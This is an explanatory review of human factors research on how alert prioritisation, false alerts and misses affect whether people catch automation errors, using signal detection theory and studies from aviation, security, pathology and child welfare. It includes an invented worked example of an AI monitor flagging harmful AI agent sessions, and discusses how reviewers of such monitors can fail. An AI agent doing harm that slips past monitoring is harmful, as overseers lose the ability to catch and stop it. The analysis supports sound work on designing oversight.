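# How Prioritised Alert Displays Affect Whether People Notice Automation Errors

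## Alerts, automation errors and what it means to notice one

A prioritised display is a screen on which an automated system ranks, groups or marks cases by the importance it assigns to them, so that a person can decide what to deal with first. Air traffic controllers, hospital staff, baggage screeners, network security analysts and people who check AI output all use such displays. An alert is a message that a case may need attention, and a reviewer (an "operator" in much of the older literature) is the person who decides what to do about it. Alert systems make mistakes, and the organisations that run them commonly rely on reviewers to catch those mistakes. Some lawmakers do too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for people to oversee high-risk AI systems because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk. Human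 factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examine whether reviewers catch the mistakes and how a display's colours, levels and order affect their chances.

An air traffic controller might have two alerts on her screen. The first, red and flashing, is for two airliners heading straight for each other. Both are on curved approaches to parallel runways, and each will turn onto its own final path well before they would meet. The alert is wrong because the software projects their present courses forward without accounting for the turns. The second alert, a grey line further down, reports that a light aircraft she is not handling has come near one that she is. The light aircraft has begun to climb into the other's path, and she has perhaps a minute to act.

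Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe conflict alerts that go off on curved approaches in this way. The grey alert is invented, but their ranking of controllers' alerts puts intruders of this kind on the third of four levels, as "informational". To handle both alerts well, the controller must dismiss the one the display ranks as most urgent and act on the one it ranks near the bottom.

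### From a score to a red alert

Most alert systems calculate a score for each case, such as a probability of disease or a predicted distance between two aircraft, and issue an alert if the score crosses a threshold. A system with only these two states, alert or no alert, is a binary alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a simulated traffic display with a binary alarm. The border of the display turned red when the software predicted that another aircraft would pass within three miles.

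No score separates dangerous cases from harmless ones perfectly, and the threshold determines which kind of mistake the system mostly makes. In the first of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, 46 of the 80 aircraft in each run were on conflict courses. The experimenters made the automation miss 10 of those and raise 10 alerts on harmless aircraft. In the second experiment they imitated a lower threshold, with 4 missed conflicts and 16 alerts on harmless aircraft, so the total was still 20 mistakes. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, and a designer who wants fewer of both needs a better score.

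A designer can also set more than one threshold on the score. In other sessions of the first experiment, an amber border marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, the close calls that were hardest to judge. An alert whose levels show how probable it is that something is wrong is called a likelihood alarm. Ruskin and colleagues instead propose four levels based on how soon the controller must step in, from immediate danger down to equipment faults. The two schemes can look identical on a screen, so a reviewer may read amber as "less serious" when it means "less certain".

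Urgency cues, such as colour, flashing, size or sound, add to the levels by signalling how pressing an alert is. In the radar rooms that handle American approaches and departures, the conflict alert and the intruder alert share a 1600 Hz tone, but the conflict alert pulses about twice as fast (60 milliseconds on and 60 off, against 130 and 130). Finally, the order of the queue determines what the reviewer sees first.

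### Three ways for the automation to be wrong

A false alert is an alert on a case where nothing is wrong. To notice it, the reviewer has to examine the case and reject the alert. Ruskin and colleagues divide false alarms into true false alarms, which sound although nothing has crossed the threshold, and nuisance alarms, which follow the system's rule but don't need a response. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast has worked as designed, but the person in the kitchen may still count the alarm as false. The difference matters a lot to engineers, who need to repair a fault in the first case and improve the rule in the second, but the reviewer's task is the same in both.

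False alerts can outnumber correct ones. Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route airspace needed no intervention from a controller. Nearer to airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. If every alert that needed no intervention counts as false, this value was 38% for the en route conflict alerts. This count is harsh because some of the alerts may have concerned real conflicts that the controller had already seen and planned for. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which something is wrong. Where danger is rare, even a good system will raise many of its alerts on harmless cases.

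A miss is a case that needed an alert and got none. The display does not mark it, so a reviewer can notice it only by checking cases that have no alert. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study could do this because their display showed the surrounding traffic and a three-mile ring around their own aircraft. A reviewer who receives only a list of alerts cannot find a miss from that list, however carefully they read it.

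The remaining kind is the wrong-priority error, in which the system places an alert at a higher or lower level than the case deserves. The controller's grey alert is an example. An intruder really is nearby, so a reviewer who checked only whether the alert was correct would pass it. To notice the error, the reviewer has to judge how much the case matters compared with everything else in the queue, and overrule the label. An alert placed too high is at least seen, though it takes time that other cases needed. One placed too low can have the same effect as a miss, because if the controller never reaches the grey line, she is no better off than if the system had given no alert.

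Whether a priority is wrong depends on what the alert levels represent. In one condition of Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, the amber level included 10 real conflicts and 11 harmless passes. Amber was a fair label for that mixture as an indication of uncertainty. If the levels had represented danger, the 10 real conflicts should have been red.

### Noticing an error and distrusting the system

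Gaube and colleagues describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. They also set a more demanding goal, appropriate reliance, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and continue to trust sound ones. Evaluations can easily leave out the second part. Suppose a controller rejected every en route conflict alert without looking. She would reject all the false ones and, on the 62% estimate, be right more often than not. But she would also reject the 38% that called for action, and she would not have noticed any errors. Her review would be useless, yet she would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false alerts.

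Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Applied this way, the theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the output is wrong, but some correct outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. The reviewer challenges an output whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. A challenge may mean rejecting an alert, raising one where the system raised none, or moving an alert to another level.

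Two proportions describe the result. H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer challenges, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer challenges. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn them into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), and a measure of the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

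The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. This position is the point with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 5% gives −1.64. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, where gains are harder to make, so going from 98% to 99% adds roughly ten times as much to z as going from 50% to 51%.

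Sensitivity, d′, is then the distance between the average impression left by wrong outputs and the average left by correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of the reviewer's cut-off from the neutral point halfway between those averages. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards challenging outputs, and a positive c means the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before doing so. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, H is 93.32% and F is 30.85%, so the z values are 1.5 and −0.5, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. An alert reviewer with these scores tells wrong outputs from correct ones well and is somewhat quick to challenge.

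When H equals F, d′ is zero. A reviewer who challenges a random third of all outputs therefore scores zero. By convention, so does a reviewer who rejects every output, although the formula can't be used in that case because z has no finite value at 100%. General distrust of a system lowers c but need not change d′. For example, if a manager warns staff that the software is unreliable, they may start challenging more outputs of every kind, which raises both H and F. The catch rate, which is the share of automation errors that reviewers notice and correct, would also rise, and someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that the staff had become better at spotting errors.

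The distinction affects which remedies work. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion. The remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the inspectors had instead lost the ability to see the faults.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss a shift in the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received a recommendation, so people in those three groups needed less evidence to say that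 the theme was present. The fourth aided group, which had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, showed no significant shift.

A hit in that experiment was finding a theme, so the lower c does not directly measure readiness to challenge the AI system. Studies define a hit differently, so the definition is worth checking each time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are themselves language models, counts rejecting an error as a hit, which matches the definition of H above. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice, so a lean towards "yes" is a lean towards trust.

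With these formulas, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions left by wrong and correct outputs both follow normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly doubtful. A single H can also combine different types of automation error. In a test made up mostly of false alerts, a reviewer who rejects every false alert but never finds a miss may still have a fairly high H. It is safer to calculate H and F separately for alerts, silent cases and priority labels.

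### Words for how people depend on alerts

Signal detection theory describes the outcome of a review, while the terms compliance and reliance describe the behaviour that leads to it. Compliance means acting as an alert suggests, and reliance means taking no action while the system is silent. Meyer drew this distinction, and Wickens and Colcombe use it because a person may do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a controller may ignore half her alerts but still assume that nothing is wrong when the system is silent.

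Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which someone acts on a wrong output, or an omission error, in which someone fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the controller orders the two airliners apart solely because of the red alert, she makes a commission error. If she takes no action on the light aircraft because its alert is grey, her mistake is closer to an omission error. The definition would fit better if the system had missed the aircraft completely, whereas here it flagged the aircraft but gave it the wrong priority.

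Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, so infrequent checking alone does not establish it. A controller who seldom checks a system that is nearly always right may be using her attention sensibly. Judging whether she is complacent requires knowing how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

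## Setting the alert threshold and counting the errors that follow

The designer of an alert system chooses the threshold but usually cannot control the base rate. An invented example shows how much each matters.

A company runs AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages with little supervision. The agents complete 10,000 sessions a day and do something harmful in 20 of them. A separate AI monitor scores the record of each session. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful sessions and about 200 (2%) of the 9,980 harmless ones.

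| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 out of 218, or 8%, so a reviewer who opens an alert will find nothing wrong about eleven times out of twelve. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged sessions that are harmless, is 9,780 out of 9,782, or 99.98%.

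The monitor also labels each alert "high" or "low". It labels 12 of the 18 alerts on harmful sessions "high", along with 20 of the 200 alerts on harmless sessions, so 37.5% of high alerts are correct. Only 6 of the 186 low alerts, or 3.2%, are correct.

### Why alerts about rare events are mostly false

This monitor is a good detector. It flags 90% of harmful sessions (H) and 2% of harmless ones (F), so its d′ is 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. The binary alarm in Wickens and Colcombe's first cockpit experiment had a d′ of only 1.33, yet 36 of its 46 alerts (78%) were correct. More than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on conflict courses, whereas one session in 500 is harmful here.

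With p for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The first term in the denominator counts the correct alerts and the second counts the false ones. When p is small, nearly all sessions are harmless, so even a tiny F produces many false alerts. With H at 90% and F at 2%, the positive predictive value would be 98% if half of the sessions were harmful, 83% if one in ten were, and under 1% if only two a day were. A company that tested its monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions would greatly overestimate the proportion of correct alerts its reviewers would see.

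An alert that is probably false can still be informative. In the example, an alert multiplies the odds of harm by H/F, which is 45, raising them from 1:499 to about 1:11. Because harm is rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide to the monitor's usefulness. The monitor classifies about 98% of sessions correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 99.8% correctly.

To make half of its alerts correct while still flagging 18 harmful sessions, the monitor could raise only 18 false alerts a day. F would have to fall from 2% to 0.18%, which means raising d′ from 3.3 to about 4.2. Network security teams have had this problem for decades. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, cite typical false alarm rates above 90%, and as high as 99%, for network intrusion detection systems. They also cite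 Axelsson, who raised the problem in this field in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy.

### What a lower threshold costs

If the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the example's d′ can be used to calculate the share of each that would be flagged at any other threshold.

| Harmful sessions flagged | Misses | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
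|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 15 | 5 | 39 | 28% |
| 18 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| 19 | 1 | 454 | 4% |

The number of false alerts added per extra harmful session rises as more sessions are caught. Going from 10 to 15 harmful sessions caught adds 7 false alerts for each extra session, going from 15 to 18 adds 54 for each, and going from 18 to 19 adds 254.

Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, describes two considerations for setting a threshold, which conflict when dangers are rare. The first is rarity, which favours a high threshold. The top row of the table has the fewest mistakes, 14, but it misses half of the harmful sessions. The second is the harm a miss can cause, which favours a low threshold, and designers of systems that watch for catastrophes generally give it more weight. Colcombe also notes that waiting can improve the score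 itself. A collision alert that sounded at the last moment could be right every time, but it would leave the pilot no time to turn. Similarly, an AI monitor that waits until a session is over has more evidence, but by then the agent has already acted.

The table doesn't account for how reviewers respond to the alerts. Suppose the monitor flags 18 harmful sessions a day and reviewers correctly uphold 90% of those alerts, so they catch 16.2 harmful sessions a day on average. Lowering the threshold so that the monitor flags 19 also makes the queue longer and increases the share of false alarms. If reviewers then uphold less than about 85% of the genuine alerts, they catch fewer harmful sessions than before. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how the mix of errors changes people's behaviour, which several experiments have tested by varying the mix.

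### Two experiments with different mixes

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, as a stand-in for flying, while also watching a traffic display that a new aircraft entered every ten seconds. Twelve pilots had an alarm that produced equal numbers of misses and false alerts, and another twelve had one that produced four false alerts for every miss. The second group was better at telling conflicts from harmless passes (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and had a lower average tracking error (245 against 274). They were about a second slower to respond, but only when the tracking was easy or the alarm had a third, "maybe" level. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a low alert threshold is justified.

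This evidence should be treated with caution. The alarm's d′ differed only slightly between the experiments (1.33 and 1.54), and Wickens and Colcombe say that the pilots' large improvement remains to be explained. They suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to become obvious, but this can be only part of the explanation. The tracking result is also in some doubt, because Colcombe's dissertation, whose first experiment has the same figures, states in its abstract that more false alerts made tracking worse. The averages in the 2007 paper do support the direction that paper reports, but the difference was only just significant.

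The share of correct alerts fell only modestly, from 78% to about 70%, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the benefit to systems where that share is well below 50%. For the invented monitor it is 8%, far below the range they tested.

Layman and Roden recruited 52 people through a university's computing mailing lists, its IT security office and two security courses, and discarded one person's data. The participants played junior analysts who had to decide which alerts to escalate to a senior colleague. Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities in less time than it would take to travel between them. This can mean that a password was stolen, or only that the user has a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from. One group judged 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the other judged 7 true and 43 false ones, a false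 alarm rate of 86%. The experimenters did not tell participants how reliable the system was and gave no feedback during the main task.

People escalated a similar share of true alerts in both groups, with a median of 83% in the 50% group and 86% in the 86% group. Median precision, the share of escalations that were correct, was 80% in the 50% group and 33% in the 86% group. The abstract has "47% lower", but the drop is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. The 86% group also took a median of 18.8 minutes, about 40% longer than the 50% group's 13.4 minutes for the same number of alerts.

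Layman and Roden's averages suggest that the fall in precision doesn't reflect a fall in the analysts' judgement, though they write that a 50% false alarm rate would improve analyst accuracy. Both groups judged about three quarters of all alerts correctly. The average scores imply that the 50% group escalated roughly 28% of the false alerts they saw and the 86% group roughly 23%. The 86% group saw many more false alerts and very few true ones, which is enough to bring precision down to about a third. d′ is roughly 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group.

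The extra time is harder to explain away, although it may partly reflect the kind of alert, since Layman and Roden did not compare the time people spent on true and false alerts. The experiment also does not establish that frequent false alerts leave detection unharmed. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven true alerts, and that group escalated a lower mean share of them (69% against 78%), though the difference was not significant. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting phishing emails, and note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the cases were harmless. The invented monitor's 92% falls between 86% and 99%.

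### Do false alerts and misses do separate damage?

Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance, argued that people's response to an alert should depend only on how often alerts are correct, and their response to silence only on how often silence is correct. False alerts should therefore reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should reduce reliance without affecting compliance. For example, a reviewer who discovers that the AI monitor raises twice as many false alerts as she thought should trust its alerts less, but she has no new reason to open unflagged sessions.

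*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They tracked a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which failed by leaving its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

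As Meyer's argument predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm responded about as quickly when it sounded (0.37 seconds) as those with the perfect alarm (0.41). Students with the false-alert-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds to respond to genuine alerts, which is the expected loss of compliance, but their tracking was also worse in the periods before any alert, which the argument does not predict. They evidently kept looking at the gauge, even though the alarm never missed a failure and they could have left the gauge alone until it sounded.

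An earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found the same pattern. According to Dixon and colleagues, a high false alarm rate in those simulated drone flights made people look more at the raw data and less at their other tasks.

This may be more rational than it seems. The false-alert-prone alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who looked at the gauge in advance was preparing for an alarm that nearly always came. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that it should have made responses faster. They also suggest that people notice false alerts more readily than misses and come to regard the whole system as error-prone.

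Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, removed both of these complications. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, half of which contained one. Before each grid, a red cue meant the system had detected a 3 and a green cue meant it had not, so the absence of an alert was as visible as an alert. Feedback after every trial made misses as obvious as false alerts. For two groups, 90% of red cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of green cues were. For the other two, 90% of green cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of red cues were. The researchers measured compliance and reliance as shifts in each person's criterion, c, compared with blocks of trials that had no cues.

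The asymmetry remained in this experiment. Compliance with red cues did not differ detectably whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, people gave no weight to green cues, although 90% of those were correct. If false alerts did wider damage only because they are easier to see, the asymmetry should have disappeared here. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so they stop relying on the absence of an alert as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system. With 15 people in each group, the evidence that green-cue accuracy does not affect compliance is weaker than the evidence that red-cue accuracy affects reliance.

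A later synthesis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-point rise in positive predictive value, the share of alerts that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in negative predictive value, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The two slopes did not differ significantly. This shows that each behaviour follows its own kind of error. Although the synthesis has sometimes seemed to support independence, it did not relate reliance to positive predictive value, so it leaves open whether false alerts also affect reliance. The experiments that tested this indicate that they do.

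Two experiments reached different results on whether false alerts or misses do more harm, but they compared different systems. Wickens and Colcombe compared a moderately false-alert-prone system with a balanced one, and pilots did better with the first, which gave more false alerts and fewer misses. Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, and the false-alert-prone alarm, which was correct in only 56% of its alerts, did more harm. The d′ for detecting failures was 2.04 with that alarm, 2.61 with the miss-prone alarm and 3.03 with no alarm. A modest shift towards false alerts can help even if a large one does harm. Both experiments also measured harm as lost performance on tasks where nobody could get hurt. A company whose agents can delete customers' data has to add the damage from each miss, which may well outweigh the performance losses measured in the laboratory.

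### Crying wolf, and when it is reasonable to ignore an alert

After many false alerts, people respond to genuine ones late or not at all. Human factors researchers call this pattern "cry wolf", after the fable.

In laboratory experiments, people ignore more alerts when a smaller share of them are correct, but this depends heavily on whether they can check the alerts. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of correct alerts ranged from 10% to 90%. When that share was low, participants who could not check the alerts ignored a great many of them. Some ignored practically all of them, but only in conditions where half or fewer were correct. When participants could check the underlying evidence, they ignored far fewer alerts, even if checking took more effort. They ignored more again when the experimenters gave them more work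 on their other task.

When people cannot check whether an alert is correct, many follow alerts about as often as the alerts are correct, a habit called probability matching. If 70% of alerts are correct and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who follows every alert is right 70% of the time, while a person who follows a random 70% is right only 58% of the time. If following a false alert is as harmful as ignoring a correct one, following every alert is the better policy, even though it seems extreme.

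Evidence from working air traffic control is more reassuring. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from live operations, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded. They also watch the traffic, so an alert is seldom their only source of information. A reviewer who sees only a queue of alerts has no other source, so the finding may not apply to them.

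It also means that an unanswered alert is weak evidence of the cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers at American facilities did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many of the alerts were very brief. Ignoring an alert is sensible if the reviewer is already dealing with the problem, or if the problem resolves itself before anyone needs to act.

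In other cases, a check is worthwhile if the chance that something is wrong, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. For the invented monitor, assuming that a check always finds and stops the harm, the loss from a harmful session would have to be at least 2.7 times the value of the time a check takes to justify opening a high alert, and 31 times to justify opening a low one. If a check takes five minutes, 31 checks take a little over two and a half hours. Most companies would presumably spend that long to stop an agent from doing serious damage, so a reviewer who routinely skipped low alerts would be making a mistake, even though about 97% of them are harmless. Opening every silent session is much harder to justify, because only one in 4,891 is harmful and finding it would take about 400 hours.

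## How people respond when an alert is wrong or missing

Psychologists began using flight simulators in the 1990s to measure omission errors (missing what the automation did not flag) and commission errors (acting on a wrong output).

### Missed events and obeyed mistakes

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simplified flight task on a computer, in which they had to keep a marker on target and watch a set of gauges. One group also had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response and which response to make. The experimenters told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

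When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 41% of the events, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. The aided group's omissions therefore can't be explained by the events being hard to see. Aided students also followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted those instructions. The unaided group received no instructions, so it has no exactly comparable commission rate.

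Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed, for example by not loading a new altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine instruments read normal, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. No pilots flew without the automation, so the experiment can't separate the automation's influence from the difficulty of the flight.

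### Watching a system that rarely changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied people who supervise automation while doing other work. Their 24 participants steered a cursor and managed fuel tanks by hand while the automation corrected faults on a panel of engine gauges. The participants had to correct any faults it didn't. For one group, the automation corrected faults at a constant rate, which was 14 of every 16 for some people and 9 of every 16 for others. For the other group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

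People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. Average reliability was about the same in both groups, so a difference in the number of failures doesn't explain the gap. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied, so they could evidently see a failure when they were looking for one.

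It is less clear whether the constant group should be called complacent. Moray and Inagaki objected that someone who checks each gauge exactly as often as they should will still be looking elsewhere when some faults appear. This objection is much more convincing for the automation that corrected 14 of 16 faults than for the automation that failed to correct nearly half of them.

### The attention account

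Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, proposed that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute attention. In their account, a person has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. Because the automation handles one task well most of the time, the person shifts attention to the others.

The person then looks less often at the raw data the automation works from, such as gauge readings, radar tracks or the record of a session. If the automation fails between two looks, the person makes an omission error. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting conflicts. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked at the radar display less than they did when working without the aid.

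People can also look at the data without taking it in. In simulated process plants, Manzey and colleagues found that some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. The pilots' false memories of the engine fire fit this pattern, since they seem to have remembered what the message led them to expect. Anyone who audits reviewers by counting clicks would miss such errors, because the log would show a complete check.

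Skipping a check usually does no harm because the automation is usually right, and each uneventful skip makes the next one easier. People become less inclined to skip checks after they notice a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that novices and experts are both susceptible to this habit and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

People can follow wrong advice even without competing tasks, although such tasks explain the monitoring experiments well. In an experiment from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants only had to classify images of tissue samples by their mix of cells, and the evidence was on the screen. On ten samples for which the AI system gave wrong recommendations, 85 aided people made an average of 2.21 errors, while 84 unaided people made 0.69. The aided scores varied widely (standard deviation 3.17), which suggests that a minority followed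 the AI on many of the ten samples and others hardly at all.

### Effort, anchors and shared responsibility

A rival explanation is that people sensibly save effort by skipping checks that seldom change anything. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, and five of those used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers had no stake in the answers and an incentive to finish quickly. The four studies that did not find the bias all used experts on tasks from their own work. A crowd worker who skips a check may be acting rationally for herself, even if the person paying for the judgement wants it made carefully.

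Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. A reviewer who sees "high risk" before the evidence may start from that label and adjust too little, even if they are not lazy and have no competing tasks. If people anchor, the order in which they see information should matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a test of this with 150 people in Spain, who judged whether defendants were guilty. Some gave their own judgement before they saw the AI system's erroneous assessment, and others saw the assessment first. The wrong assessments did more damage when people saw them before making their own judgement.

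People may also feel less responsible for catching errors when they share a task with a machine. They often put in less effort when they work with others, and they may treat an automated aid as a colleague who is already watching. In a follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the pilot study, assigning accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Errors also have worse consequences for people who are held accountable, so the effort explanation also predicts that accountability will reduce errors.

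An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by logging what each reviewer opens and then asking what it showed. The informative cases are those in which reviewers follow wrong advice:

| What the experimenter finds | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| They opened little evidence, and open more when errors carry a higher penalty | Saving effort |
| They opened little evidence, and a higher penalty changes nothing but a lighter workload does | Overstretched attention |
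| They opened the decisive evidence but cannot report what it showed | Looking without taking in |
| They report the evidence correctly, and do better when they judge before seeing the advice | Anchoring |
| They check less when they believe that a colleague will check after them | Diffusion of responsibility |

The same team may show more than one pattern, and the remedies differ. Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's label might help those who anchor on the label, but it would do little for those who have no time to read the evidence.

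### Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned

A person who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given the same answer without it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* by comparing each expert's judgement of an image with their earlier, unaided judgement of it. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images unaided, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on display. In each round, half of the estimates had to be made within a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a working model rather than a script, and they were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

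Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum proportion of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, a correct unaided estimate became wrong after the AI gave wrong advice. In another 29, a wrong estimate became correct after the AI gave correct advice. Switching towards the AI therefore lost more correct classifications than it gained. Yet the AI reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

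The 7% understates how often experts who were initially right switched to a wrong answer after incorrect AI advice. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and neither kind could produce this error. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 23% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later without any help, and nobody in the experiment repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

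The countdown did not make reversals more frequent, with 19 among 280 estimates in each condition. The reversed estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, with a mean error of 27.8 points against 19.4. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be due to chance. People also moved further towards the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), their movement rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

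Rosbach and colleagues also modelled the aided estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The researchers interpret the AI's weight of 0.44 as anchoring. Part of that weight would probably appear even if the experts had ignored the advice, because a fresh estimate and the AI's estimate both tend to be higher when the image contains more tumour cells. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. This difference is more informative than the weight itself, though rushed experts may also make less consistent estimates of their own, which could contribute to it. Giving weight to advice is not in itself an error, and the experts' average accuracy improved.

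### Call screeners who were shown the wrong scores

Workers on the job sometimes correct automated errors without anyone pointing them out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

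A technical fault gave the tool wrong values, often zeros, for some inputs. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly labelled mandatory.

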